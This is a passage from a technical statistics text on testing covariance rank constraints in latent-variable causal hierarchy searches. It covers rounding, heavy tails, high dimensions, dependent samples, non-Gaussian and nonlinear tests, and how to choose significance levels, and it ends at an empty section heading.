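Survey answers such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" are rounded versions of an underlying continuous attitude, and rounding can change the rank itself. For example, four children of one latent variable can be split into two pairs, each with one child that has correlation 0.9 with the latent variable and one that has 0.5. The matrix of correlations between the pairs has entries 0.81, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.25, so its determinant is zero. If we record only whether each variable is above or below its median, and the variables are normal, a correlation ρ becomes (2/π) arcsin ρ. The four correlations are then about 0.60, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.16, and the determinant is 0.0084.

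That is almost as large as the 0.0088 that separated non-siblings in the hard version of the running example. By the power formula for normal data, a 5% test would reject these true siblings roughly half the time with 20,000 samples and almost always with 200,000. More data makes the problem worse, because the test correctly detects that the rounded variables have a higher rank. The two-category case is extreme, but Dong and colleagues show that the problem persists with three. In their example, a block has rank 1 for the continuous variables but rank 3 for the coded answers, even with unlimited data. The codes are also arbitrary, since 1, 2, 2.1 would express the same order as 1, 2, 3.

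One fix is to estimate the correlations of the underlying continuous variables. The share of people in each category gives the cut points, and maximum likelihood then gives the correlation that best explains how often each pair of answers occurs together. This restores the right rank as the sample size goes to infinity, but the estimates are noisier than correlations computed from continuous data. The chi-square distribution doesn't account for the extra noise, so too many true constraints get p-values near zero.

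Dong and colleagues instead obtain the distribution by shuffling. For continuous data, their test works as follows:

1. Compute the canonical variables, which are the paired linear combinations behind the canonical correlations, and set aside the first r pairs.
2. Compute T from the remaining pairs. If the rank is at most r and the data are normal, the remaining variables on one side are independent of those on the other.
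3. Shuffle the samples on one side, which destroys any relation that was left, and recompute T.
4. Repeat, and take as the p-value the share of shuffles with a T at least as large as the original.

Linear combinations of answer codes would be meaningless, so for rounded data the test shuffles the answers themselves. After each shuffle, it re-estimates the underlying correlations and applies the original combinations to them.

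Dong and colleagues ran 3,000 simulated trials per comparison, with 200 shuffles per test. They drew the covariance matrices at random and cut some of the variables into three categories at random points. At a nominal 5% level, the permutation test rejected true constraints close to 5% of the time, as did the ordinary test when run on the original continuous values. The ordinary test failed badly on both the answer codes and the estimated correlations. The permutation test's rate of type II errors (failures to reject a false null hypothesis) was low and fell as the sample grew, although the ordinary test's rate was lower when run on the continuous values. On fully continuous data the two tests performed almost identically, so shuffling reduces power very little.

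Miscalibration also affected the recovered graphs. Dong and colleagues ran the PC algorithm, a standard search for graphs without latent variables, on partly rounded data. They scored the recovered edges with F1, which combines the share of true edges found with the share of reported edges that are true. As the sample size grew from 500 to 2,000, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.96 with the permutation test but fell from 0.81 to 0.78 with the usual correlation test.

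They then analyzed about 20,000 people's answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire with five answer options. When they applied the ordinary test to the answer codes, all the p-values tended to be tiny, and the search found no structure until they lowered the significance level to around 10⁻¹⁰. For a test with one degree of freedom, that level raises the critical value from 3.84 to about 42 and multiplies the sample size needed for 80% power by almost seven. At that level, the search no longer rejects every true constraint, but it risks many false merges.

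With the permutation test, the search found two latent variables behind seven openness items and two behind six neuroticism items. One neuroticism variable related mainly to emotions and the other to stress. The groupings are plausible, but nobody knows the true graph, so the simulations are much better evidence for the test.

### Heavy tails that variables share

The distribution of T also depends on how often extreme values occur. Let u and v be the remaining canonical variables in a test of rank 1 on a 2-by-2 block, scaled to variance 1. If the null hypothesis is true, their estimated correlation has a variance of about E[u²v²]/N, where E denotes the average. This average is 1 when u and v are independent, as the chi-square distribution requires. But uncorrelated variables can still tend to be large in the same samples, and then the average exceeds 1.

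Elliptical distributions have this property. In Feng's description, each sample is a random direction, stretched by the scatter matrix and multiplied by a random length that all the variables share. The average of u²v² is then one third of the *kurtosis*, which is a variable's fourth moment divided by the square of its variance and equals 3 for normal data. A multivariate t distribution with six degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 6, so T is about twice as large as it should be. A nominal 5% test then rejects about 17% of true constraints with one degree of freedom, and about 49% with nine, as when a pair is compared with all ten other variables.

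In the linear hierarchy model itself, heavy tails do much less harm. With equal coefficients, the difference between two true siblings X1 and X2 contains only their own noise, because L1 cancels. The model assumes that the noise terms are independent, so this difference is independent of all the other variables, and E[u²v²] is 1 whatever the shape of the tails. With unequal coefficients, the same argument works for a weighted difference. The approximation fails when something outside the model makes many variables extreme at once, such as a respondent who ticks the last box on every question. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020) say in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* that the test is sensitive to departures from normality, particularly when there are outliers.

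If the data are elliptical, dividing T by one third of the kurtosis corrects it in large samples. A researcher can check this assumption by computing the kurtosis of each variable separately, since all variables in an elliptical distribution have the same kurtosis. *A New Test for High-Dimensional Elliptical Distributions* (2026) builds a formal test on this property. If the values clearly differ, no single correction factor is justified, though similar values don't prove that the data are elliptical.

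A robust replacement for the covariance matrix needs to preserve the ranks of its blocks. Of the alternatives that Feng covers, Tyler's shape matrix does this under an elliptical distribution, because it estimates a multiple of the covariance matrix. The spatial-sign covariance matrix, which first rescales every sample to length 1, generally preserves the eigenvectors but not the ranks of the blocks. Shuffling doesn't correct the error rates, because it pairs a large u with an ordinary v and so removes the dependence that inflated T. A bootstrap that resamples whole rows keeps that dependence.

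### Many variables relative to samples

When a block has many variables on both sides, canonical correlation analysis can almost always find combinations that correlate by chance. Such blocks are typical of the upper levels of a hierarchy, where a latent variable may have many surrogates. *Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2017) derives how the estimated canonical correlations behave when p/N and q/N stay fixed as N grows.

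Write c₁ = p/N and c₂ = q/N, with c₁ + c₂ below 1. If the two sets are independent, the largest estimated canonical correlation doesn't go to zero but settles at a noise edge, whose square is

( √(c₁(1 − c₂)) + √(c₂(1 − c₁)) )².

A true correlation ρ pushes an estimate above this edge only if

ρ² > √( c₁c₂ / ((1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)) ).

Below that threshold, the largest estimates settle at the same edge as pure noise. Above it, the squared estimate approaches ρ²(1 − c₁ + c₁/ρ²)(1 − c₂ + c₂/ρ²), which is still too large but can be solved for ρ. With 100 variables on each side, the formulas give:

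| | N = 2,000 | N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| p/N and q/N | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Noise edge for the estimated correlation | 0.436 | 0.141 |
| Smallest detectable true correlation | 0.229 | 0.071 |
| Typical estimate if the true correlation is 0.2 | 0.436 | 0.224 |
| Typical estimate if the true correlation is 0.3 | 0.452 | 0.315 |

At N = 2,000, a largest canonical correlation of 0.44 is not evidence of a relationship, although the same correlation between two single variables would be overwhelming evidence of one. Ten times as many samples would lower the threshold only by a factor of about 3.2. Bao and colleagues confirmed this behavior in simulations with 500 and 1,000 variables and 5,000 samples, where a true squared correlation of 0.16 fell just below the threshold of 0.17 and its estimate stayed at about 0.50.

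The test can have the right size even when the correlations are inflated, because T includes Bartlett's multiplier. When two sets of 100 normal variables are independent and N = 2,000, the average of T for r = 0 is only about 5 above its 10,000 degrees of freedom, against a standard deviation of about 141, and the test rejects about 5% of the time. At N = 300, the average is roughly 470 above the degrees of freedom, and the test rejects about 94% of the time. Yang and Pan (2015), in *Independence Test for High Dimensional Data Based on Regularized Canonical Correlation Coefficients*, also warn that the classical test does not work well when the numbers of variables are comparable to N. They note that the spread of estimates under independence also appears in non-normal data.

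Even at N = 2,000, where the size is right, the test has little power against a single weak correlation, because T adds up a hundred terms that are almost all noise. It detects one true correlation of 0.3 about 36% of the time. A test that uses only the largest estimate would detect it about 79% of the time, judging by the limiting distributions that Bao and colleagues derive, but this advantage could disappear if there were many weak correlations. Yang and Pan propose a different statistic, which adds a constant to the diagonal of one covariance matrix to stabilize the calculation and works even with more variables than samples. It tests only complete independence, so it does not replace a test of rank 1 or 2.

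### Samples that are not independent

Ten measurements of the same person usually carry less information than one measurement each of ten people. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent samples that would estimate a quantity as precisely as the N dependent ones do. For the leftover correlation in a rank test, it depends on how strongly u and v each persist from one sample to the next. Suppose that the samples come in groups of m, that two values of u from the same group have correlation φᵤ, and that two values of v have correlation φᵥ. If u and v are unrelated to each other, the effective sample size is

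N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) φᵤ φᵥ).

For example, 200 people measured ten times each give N = 2,000. If φᵤ and φᵥ are both 0.6, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.36 = 4.24 and N_eff is about 472. Treating the 2,000 samples as independent makes T 4.24 times as large as it should be. With one degree of freedom, the test then rejects about 34% of true constraints instead of 5%. With nine, if all the leftover combinations persist equally, it rejects about 91%.

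The formula contains a product, so dependence between samples does not affect the test's size if either u or v is independent across samples. For true siblings X1 and X2, u is the difference of their noise terms. If people's traits persist but the noise in each answer is new every time, φᵤ is 0 and the test keeps its size, even though the samples are dependent. The size becomes wrong when the noise persists too, for example because a person misreads the same question every time. One dataset can therefore have a different effective sample size for every block, and a single figure computed from the average of one variable may be far off.

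When the groups are known, the bootstrap can resample whole groups instead of single rows. Chen and Fang's method allows this because it needs only a consistent bootstrap, and their own application uses clustered data. Winkler and colleagues restrict the shuffles in a permutation test to those that preserve the group structure, which loses some power. A rougher correction is to multiply T by N_eff/N.

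Preprocessing can also create dependence. Researchers often remove the influence of age or sex by regression and analyze the residuals, which are no longer fully independent. Winkler and colleagues show that a simple permutation test on such residuals rejects too often. They transform the N residuals into N − R values that can be shuffled, where R is the number of variables removed, including the intercept. In the chi-square version, subtracting R from the multiplier is enough.

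### A calibration check

A researcher can measure the size of the test directly by creating data that resemble the real data but are known to satisfy the null hypothesis. For continuous data with many more samples than variables, the steps are:

1. Choose a block and a rank r, and compute the canonical variables u₁, u₂ and so on for one side and v₁, v₂ and so on for the other.
2. For every i above r, replace vᵢ with vᵢ − ρ̂ᵢuᵢ. This removes the leftover correlations, so the new block has rank r at most, while outliers and groups stay largely as they were.
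3. Draw 1,000 new datasets of the original size by sampling rows with replacement, or whole groups if the samples are dependent.
4. Run the rank test on each dataset and record the share of rejections at the 5% level.

If the true size is 5%, the share will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. If the share is clearly higher, the 95th percentile of the 1,000 values of T is a better critical value than the one from the chi-square table. When the r-th canonical correlation is close to zero, it makes sense to repeat the check with that correlation removed as well and use the larger of the two critical values.

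Rounded answers need a different way of generating the datasets. The researcher can estimate the underlying correlations, set the leftover canonical correlations to zero, simulate normal data with the resulting correlations, and cut the data at the estimated cut points. Simulation is also safer than a bootstrap when there are many variables, because a bootstrap repeats some rows and omits others, which inflates the canonical correlations further.

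Shuffling is a third option, with two limitations. First, Winkler and colleagues show that shuffling the original rows is valid only for r = 0, because it also destroys the first r correlations. For larger r, the researcher has to shuffle only the leftover canonical variables. Second, when the data have shared heavy tails, shuffling could give an estimated size near 5% for a test that rejects half of all true constraints.

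The same procedure can measure power. After step 2, the researcher adds a small multiple of uᵣ₊₁ back to vᵣ₊₁, enough to create a correlation of, say, 0.05, and counts how often the test detects it. If the test detects it in only a quarter of the datasets, a failure to reject on the real data is weak evidence that the variables share a parent.

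## Tests for non-Gaussian and nonlinear data

Non-normal (non-Gaussian) data can cause errors, but they also contain information that covariances lack. In the running example, no rank test can show whether L0 causes L1 or L1 causes L0, but an independence test can if the data are non-normal.

### Canceling the latent influence

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs*, propose such a test for linear models with non-normal noise. For two sets of observed variables, A and B, it works as follows:

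1. Compute the cross-covariance block between A and B.
2. Find weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum W of the variables in A has zero covariance with every variable in B.
3. Test whether W is fully independent of B, and not merely uncorrelated with it.

If W is independent of B, the pair satisfies the *generalized independent noise condition*, or GIN. For the siblings X1 and X2 against the other ten variables, the weights 1 and −1 cancel L1, so X1 − X2 is independent of the other ten. For X1 and X4 against the other ten, no weights achieve this, because the block has rank 2. So far, GIN gives the same answers as a rank test.

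The two methods differ when B is small. L1 and L2 are both children of L0, so L1 = gL0 + e1 and L2 = gL0 + e2, where e1 and e2 are independent noise terms. Let A be {X1, X4} and compare it with one variable at a time:

- Against X7, the weights are 1 and −1. L0 cancels, which leaves W = a(e1 − e2) plus the noise of X1 and X4. X7 contains none of these terms, so W is independent of it.
- Against X2, the weights are g² and −1. W is uncorrelated with X2, but both contain L0 and e1. If these are not normal, W and X2 are dependent.

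Now suppose that L1 causes L0 instead. All covariances and weights stay the same, but the two results swap. W is now independent of X2 because L1 cancels completely, and it depends on X7 because L1 and the noise of L0 remain in both W and X7. The two tests together show the causal direction. A rank test is uninformative here because a block with one column can't have a rank above 1.

GIN also needs fewer variables than the rank search. *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extends GIN to hierarchies and requires a set of k latent variables to have 2k pure children and at least one more neighbor. For k = 1, that is three neighbors instead of four. The same group's 2022 algorithm for hierarchies is the special case in which every cluster has a single latent parent.

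### The kernel independence test

Step 3 needs a test that can detect any form of dependence. Xie and colleagues used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which checks whether samples with similar values of one variable also tend to have similar values of the other. For W and X7 the calculation is:

1. For every two samples i and j, compute the similarity exp(−(Wᵢ − Wⱼ)²/2s²), where the kernel width s determines how close two values must be to count as similar. Do the same for X7.
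2. Center each of the two N-by-N tables, so that all rows and columns average zero.
3. Multiply the tables entry by entry and take the average.

With unlimited data, the result is zero only if the variables are independent. On a sample it is always somewhat positive, and shuffling the values of X7 shows how large it gets by chance. The width s matters because a very large s reduces HSIC to the squared covariance, which the choice of weights has already pushed to zero. Each table also grows with the square of the sample size, reaching 400 million entries for 20,000 samples.

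When B has several variables, Xie and colleagues test W against each of them separately and combine the p-values by Fisher's method. They compare the combined statistic, −2 Σ ln pₖ, with a chi-square distribution with 2c degrees of freedom, where c is the number of p-values. Testing one variable at a time misses no dependence in this model, because W can be dependent on B only if it shares a non-normal noise term with some member of B. But Fisher's method requires independent p-values, and here they all involve the same W and correlated variables. In the worst case, where ten comparisons all give the same p-value, the combined test would reject whenever that p-value fell below 0.21, so its size would be 21% instead of 5%. A safer method is to shuffle whole rows of B, which preserves the dependence among its variables, and recompute the combined statistic after each shuffle.

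Shuffling doesn't correct for error in the weights. The search estimates them from the sample, so a little of the shared latent influence stays in W and makes it slightly dependent on X7. In the test against X7, the true ratio of the weights has absolute value 1. With g = 0.7 and N = 1,000, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.12 for a = 0.8 and about 0.55 for a = 0.4. Fitting the weights to the same data has the opposite effect, because it forces the sample covariance to zero and removes dependence that would otherwise have contributed to HSIC. Both effects shrink at the same rate as the chance fluctuations in the test, so more data doesn't make them negligible, and the test's true size can be above or below 5%.

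Estimating the weights on one half of the data and testing on the other half makes things worse. The covariance between W and X7 in the second half then contains the sampling error of both halves, which doubles its variance. For a simple correlation test, this raises the size from 5% to about 17% at any sample size. (Using 90% of the data for the weights would reduce it to about 6%.)

If B has at least as many variables as A, usually no weights make every sample covariance exactly zero. The natural choice is then the weights that make the covariances as small as possible, and the remaining covariance also affects the test.

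### Normal and nearly normal data

GIN adds nothing to a rank test if the data are normal, because jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent. The condition then holds whenever suitable weights exist, and whether they exist depends only on the rank of the block. In the example, W would be independent of both X7 and X2, whichever way the arrow points.

Two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both sums is normal (the Darmois–Skitovich theorem). A single shared non-normal term is therefore enough to make W and B dependent.

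How many samples it takes to detect that dependence depends on how far the data are from normal. Suppose that L0 and all the noise terms have the same symmetric distribution, up to scale, and let κ be its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, which is zero for a normal variable). In the test against X2, the values of W and X2 are uncorrelated but their squares are not. The covariance of the squares is

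2κa⁴g⁴(1 − g²)².

Learning the direction of an arrow can take far more samples than finding the cluster. With a = 0.8 and g = 0.7, a test based on this covariance needs roughly 4,800 samples for 80% power if the distribution is uniform (κ = −1.2), and about 700,000 if κ is only −0.12. HSIC also tests for many other forms of dependence, so it would probably need more. For the same a and g, a rank test needs about 34 samples to find that X1 and X4 have different parents.

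Both GIN papers argue that non-normal data should be common, since a sum of independent variables is exactly normal only if every one of them is. That is true, but a sum of non-normal variables can still be very close to normal. A sum of ten equally important independent terms has a tenth of their excess kurtosis, which raises the required sample size about a hundredfold. This is a serious problem for variables that combine many small influences.

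The published simulations avoid this difficulty. Xie and colleagues generated noise by raising a uniform variable to the fifth power, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 2.8, and ran each design ten times. In a design with three latent and nine observed variables, the search made clustering errors in three runs at N = 500, two at 1,000 and none at 2,000. In a design with four latent variables, two of which shared the same children, it made errors in four, three and one runs at the same sample sizes. With only ten runs, even zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

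More variables also led to more errors. On random graphs with 2,000 samples, the search missed 2% of the latent variables when there were 15 observed variables and 15% when there were 60.

They also applied the method to a teacher burnout survey. The search grouped the questions about role conflict with those about decision making under one latent variable, although the model's designer had given them separate factors. This may be a false merge, but the true structure is unknown.

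### What Shah and Peters rule out

A more ambitious search might drop linearity and test conditional independence directly. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Let U, V and C be continuous variables, with the null hypothesis that U and V are independent given C. If a test rejects with probability at most α under every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, then it also rejects with probability at most α under every continuous distribution that violates it. Such a test is no better than rejecting at random, at any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

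The proof starts with any distribution in which U and V are dependent given C. It rounds U to a finite number of binary digits and writes those digits far down the binary expansion of C. This changes C by a negligible amount, but the new C determines the rounded U exactly. The rounded U is therefore independent of V given the new C, so the null hypothesis is true. A little added noise keeps the distribution continuous. Because the data are almost the same as before, the test rejects almost equally often. A test with power well above its nominal level against the original distribution would therefore reject the true null hypothesis too often under the new one.

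For the tests in a hierarchy search, the theorem has these consequences:

- It covers general-purpose tests of independence given a continuous observed variable, such as the kernel tests that some searches without latent variables use. It does not cover a discrete C with a few values, because a researcher can test each value separately.
- It does not cover covariance rank tests, whose null hypothesis concerns only covariances. These tests still need limits on extreme values, but bounded data meet that requirement.
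- It does not cover HSIC applied to W and B, because nothing is held fixed. With known weights, shuffling gives the correct size at any N. With estimated weights that guarantee is lost, for the reason given above.
- It does cover the claim that some continuous latent variable separates A from B, if the model places no restriction on how that variable acts. A test that never uses C is still a test in the sense of the theorem, so leaving C unmeasured is no way around it.

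The number of latent variables is testable only under linearity or some substitute for it. Without such an assumption, one latent variable could encode the values of several others in its digits.

When the conditioning variable C is observed, Shah and Peters suggest regressing U and V on C, multiplying the two residuals in each sample, and testing whether the products average zero. This test, the *generalized covariance measure*, has approximately the right false-positive rate if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/N. It can't detect dependence that leaves the average product at zero.

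### Rank from the curvature of the density

A covariance measures only linear association, so curved relations can give even true siblings a block of full rank. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, replace the covariance block with a matrix of second derivatives of the log density. For values a of the variables in A and b of those in B, the entries of this *cross-Hessian* are

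Hᵢⱼ(a, b) = ∂² log p(a, b) / ∂aᵢ ∂bⱼ.

If A and B are independent, the log density is a sum of one part for a and one for b, and H is zero everywhere. If k latent variables with values l separate A from B, the rank follows in three steps:

1. Given l, A and B are independent, so the mixed derivatives of log p(a, b | l) are zero.
2. Since l is unknown, p(a, b) averages over its possible values. H then equals the covariance, given a and b, between two sets of derivatives, ∂ log p(a | l)/∂a and ∂ log p(b | l)/∂b.
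3. Assume that these derivatives are affine in l, which means that the first has the form u(a) + V_A(a)l and the second has the same form with V_B(b). Then H = V_A(a) · Cov(l | a, b) · V_B(b)ᵀ.

The middle factor is k-by-k, so H has rank at most k. The rank is exactly k if the observed values leave some uncertainty about every direction of l and both A and B depend on every direction. For normal data from a linear model, H is the negative of a block of the inverse covariance matrix and has the same rank as the covariance block.

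The affine-derivative assumption is less restrictive than linearity, but it still excludes many ordinary models. It allows X = exp(L + noise) with normal noise, where x times the derivative is l − log x − 1. It does not allow X = f(L) + normal noise for a curved f, because the derivative is then proportional to f(l) − x. A nonlinear transformation may therefore be applied after the noise is added, but not before. If the latent variables in the first model are also normal, each observed variable is a transformed normal variable, and it may be easier to undo the transformation by converting the variable's ranks to normal scores and then run the ordinary rank test.

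Li and colleagues also bound the error when the assumption holds only approximately. If a and b confine l to a ball of radius δ, the error in H is of order δ³, while H is at most of order δ². The approximation is therefore best when the measurements are precise and the curvature is mild.

### Estimating the cross-Hessian

The density is unknown, so the method first estimates it by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of width h on every sample and averages the bumps. Differentiating the logarithm of this estimate twice gives Ĥ. The rank estimate then works as follows:

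1. Resample the data with replacement many times, recompute Ĥ at the same point, and record how far it moves each time, measured by the largest singular value of the change.
2. Take a high quantile of these distances as the threshold. If it is smaller than a fixed fraction of the largest singular value of Ĥ, use that fraction instead.
3. Count the singular values of Ĥ above the threshold.
4. Repeat at several points where the density is not too low, and report the most common count.

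A theorem gives conditions for the count at one point to be correct. Suppose that the error in Ĥ is at most α with probability at least 1 − η, and that the smallest nonzero singular value of the true H exceeds 2α. Then the number of singular values of Ĥ above α equals the rank of H with probability at least 1 − η, because an error of at most α moves each singular value by at most α. Those that should be zero stay at or below the threshold, and the others stay above it.

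The bootstrap threshold lacks this guarantee, and Li and colleagues don't claim that it leads to the right rank even with unlimited data. One problem is that the bumps blur the density, which causes a systematic error. They blur the density estimated from resampled data in the same way, so the bootstrap measures only the random error.

With too little data, the search may reject true siblings, whereas an ordinary rank test accepts everything. The search accepts four variables as siblings only if all three ways of splitting them into pairs give an estimated rank of exactly 1. When data are scarce the threshold is high, so the estimate may be 0.

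Li and colleagues ran simulations with up to 9,000 samples in which each latent variable had its own observed children, related to it by nonlinear functions such as sine and hyperbolic tangent. These models violate the affine assumption because the noise enters after the function is applied. With 3,000 samples, four latent variables and a noise level of 0.15, the F1 score was 0.999 for the clusters and 0.964 for the graph among the latent variables. Raising the noise level to 1 reduced the scores to 0.71 and 0.54. At the low noise level, widening the range of the latent variables raised the average number of wrong edges from 0.19 to 2.4. Both results fit the error bound. The high scores therefore apply to precise measurements of latent variables with a limited range.

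### The Jacobian of a regression

Prashant, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Latent Hierarchical Causal Models*, use only the average of B given A, f(a) = E[B | A = a]. The Jacobian of f, written J, is the matrix of derivatives of each predicted variable in B with respect to each variable in A. In a linear model with normal data, J is the matrix of regression coefficients, which has the same rank as the covariance block.

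For nonlinear models, they assume that a smooth function g(a) with only k components captures all the information in A about k separating latent variables. The prediction of B then depends on a only through g(a). By the chain rule, J is the product of a matrix with k columns and one with k rows, so its rank is at most k. A faithfulness assumption excludes lower ranks. It excludes, for example, a latent variable that changes only the spread of B, which would leave f constant and J zero.

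Li and colleagues point out that the existence of g is a strong assumption. In a linear model with normal data, the best prediction of the latent variables can serve as g. In a nonlinear model, a may affect both the best guess about a latent variable and the uncertainty around it, in which case one number per latent variable is not enough.

Prashant and colleagues learn the graph by continuous optimization instead of making a sequence of separate rank decisions. A researcher could estimate the rank for a single pair of sets by fitting a smooth regression of B on A, differentiating it at several points, and counting the singular values above a threshold, as with the cross-Hessian. This takes one derivative instead of two and requires smoothing over only the variables in A.

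In the simulations of Li and colleagues, the cross-Hessian search scored an average F1 of 0.97 for the latent graph, against 0.44 for the method of Prashant and colleagues. The comparison was unfair because the simulated graphs violated the second method's assumption that all observed descendants of a latent variable are the same number of steps below it. In these graphs, a latent variable had its own observed children one step down and the observed children of its latent children two steps down.

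### Error and the number of variables

Kernel density estimates deteriorate quickly as the number of variables grows, because the samples spread out and fewer of them lie near any given point. For a block with s variables in total, counting both sides, Li and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − η the error in Ĥ is at most a constant times

h² + √( log(C₀/η) / (N h^(s+4)) ),

where C₀ is another constant. The first term is the blur and the second is the random error. Widening the bumps increases one and reduces the other. The best balance is h proportional to N^(−1/(s+8)), which makes the error proportional to N^(−2/(s+8)). The error in a covariance shrinks as N^(−1/2), whatever the size of the block.

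Standard results on kernel regression imply that the error in estimating the Jacobian shrinks as N^(−2/(p+6)), where p is the number of variables in A. The table shows how many times more data each method needs to halve its error.

| Variables in A and B | Covariance block | Jacobian | Cross-Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 and 3 | 4 | 23 | 128 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 32 | 256 |
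| 2 and 10 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |

These factors greatly increase the number of samples needed to detect small differences between latent variables. For {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} with normal data, the second singular value of H is about 0.90 when a = 0.8 and g = 0.7, and about 0.04 when a = 0.4 and g = 0.9. The error would have to be about 22 times smaller in the second case, which would take about 120 million times as many samples if the constants in the bound stayed the same. The covariance rank test needs about 190 times as many samples in the second case, 6,400 instead of 34.

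The choice of h can make this worse. Li and colleagues select h by cross-validation, based on how well the estimated density predicts held-out samples. The best h for estimating a density is typically proportional to N^(−1/(s+4)), which is too small for estimating its second derivatives. With that choice, N h^(s+4) stays constant, so the random error in Ĥ does not shrink as N grows. Selecting h by the accuracy of the derivatives would avoid this.

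A search based on the cross-Hessian therefore has to use small blocks. Comparing a pair with all the other variables, as is usual for covariances, would involve twelve variables in the running example. Li and colleagues test four variables at a time and keep three as siblings only if they pass with every possible fourth. This rule catches cases such as X1, X2, X3 and X4, which look like siblings when tested alone, but keeping any group of three then depends on many rank decisions.

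## Choosing a significance level across many tests

A hierarchy search makes many rank decisions, and researchers often apply one significance level, such as 5%, to all of them. A cluster forms when the test does not reject, so a lower level makes clusters easier to obtain, including false ones, whereas in most research it makes findings harder to obtain.

### What the level trades off

Twenty independent tests of true constraints, each at the 5% level, all pass with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. At the 0.1% level this probability rises to 0.98, but the tests have less power. The table shows both effects in the running example for a = 0.8, g = 0.9 and N = 200, with each pair tested against the other ten variables. The second and third columns treat the tests as independent, which is only roughly true.

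| Level | All 12 sibling pairs pass | No family loses a member | {X1, X4} wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 64% | 2% |
| 10% | 28% | 89% | 5% |
| 5% | 54% | 97% | 9% |
| 1% | 89% | over 99% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 99% | over 99% | 47% |

The third column is higher than the second because a family of three stays complete despite one wrong rejection, whereas a single wrong pass among the 54 non-sibling pairs merges two families. In this example, 5% is arguably too strict. Raising the level to 10% roughly halves the chance that {X1, X4} passes, while the chance of keeping every family complete falls only from 97% to 89%. The best compromise depends on a, g and N, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

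Some searches use non-rejections for two purposes. RLCD, the algorithm of Dong and colleagues for graphs with causally related hidden variables, first removes the edge between two observed variables if a rank test does not reject their independence given some others. It then looks for latent variables only among groups of observed variables that are still densely connected. A lower significance level removes more edges in the first phase, which can hide a latent variable with weak effects, and accepts more low ranks in the second, which can merge clusters. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied RLCD to questionnaires and used the graph to name unlabeled items and latent variables. In such an application, a false merge could give two traits a single name.

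### Millions of candidate groups

The running example has 66 pairs. With 4,096 variables there are about 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples.

If the 4,096 variables form families of three, there are about 1,365 families and 4,100 sibling pairs, and nearly all of the 8.4 million pairs are non-siblings. At a level of 5%, the tests would wrongly reject about 205 sibling pairs, but only about ten families would lose a member if the tests were independent. False merges are a much bigger problem. A test with 99.99% power would miss about 840 non-sibling pairs, which gives each family an average of 1.2 false links. A random network with more than one link per node on average usually has one very large connected cluster. If the misses were scattered at random, that cluster would contain about a third of all families.

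### What each rule controls

| Rule | What it limits | Limit on false merges |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Chance of rejecting any one true constraint | None |
| Level that shrinks with N | Both errors, but only as N goes to infinity | None at a given N |
| Bonferroni correction | Chance of rejecting at least one true constraint | None |
| False discovery rate | Expected share of true constraints among the rejected ones | None |
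| Threshold on the next canonical correlation | Size of the departure that counts as zero | Depends on N |
| Equivalence test | Chance of accepting a departure above a chosen bound | Yes |

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 66 pairs, each test runs at 0.076%, which raises the critical value from 16.9 to 28.6. With the settings of the first table, {X1, X4} then passes about half the time. For 8.4 million pairs, the level is 6 × 10⁻⁹, and a test with one degree of freedom needs about 5.6 times as many samples for 80% power as it does at 5%. The correction makes the tests less likely to reject true constraints but more likely to accept false ones, which is the more damaging error.

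The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of rejections that are wrong. In the family-of-three example, a procedure that rejected all 8.4 million pairs would make about 4,100 wrong rejections, a rate of 0.05%. It would easily meet a 5% target without finding a single cluster. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, wouldn't normally reject everything, but when most null hypotheses are clearly false, it behaves much like testing at a fixed 5% level.

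A consistency proof requires the level to shrink, but slowly enough for the power against every fixed departure to approach 1. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, use a rule of this kind in a proof, where they treat an estimated association as zero if it is below √(ln N / N). Applied to the last canonical correlation in a 2-by-2 block, the rule corresponds to these levels:

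- about 3% at N = 100
- 0.9% at N = 1,000
- 0.24% at N = 10,000
- 0.02% at N = 1,000,000

A threshold ten times as large would also be consistent, and so would a 5% level that starts to shrink only after a trillion samples. Consistency therefore gives no guidance on the level for a particular dataset, except that small samples call for larger levels. Accordingly, *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* (2025) tries levels of up to 0.3 for its independence test in small-sample experiments.

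A significance level implies a threshold on the estimate of the next canonical correlation, which is ρ₂ when the null hypothesis is rank 1. In the test against ten variables, a 5% level rejects when the estimated ρ₂ exceeds 0.29 at N = 200, 0.092 at N = 2,000 and 0.029 at N = 20,000. With enough data, the test rejects because of departures too small to matter, such as those caused by slight nonlinearity. The level of 10⁻¹⁰ that Dong and colleagues needed on the personality data amounts, for one degree of freedom and 20,000 samples, to ignoring correlations below about 0.046. Stating the correlation threshold directly is clearer, but a fixed threshold doesn't account for noise. At N = 200, true siblings typically have an estimated ρ₂ of about 0.2, so a threshold of 0.1 would reject almost all of them.

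### Reversing the null hypothesis

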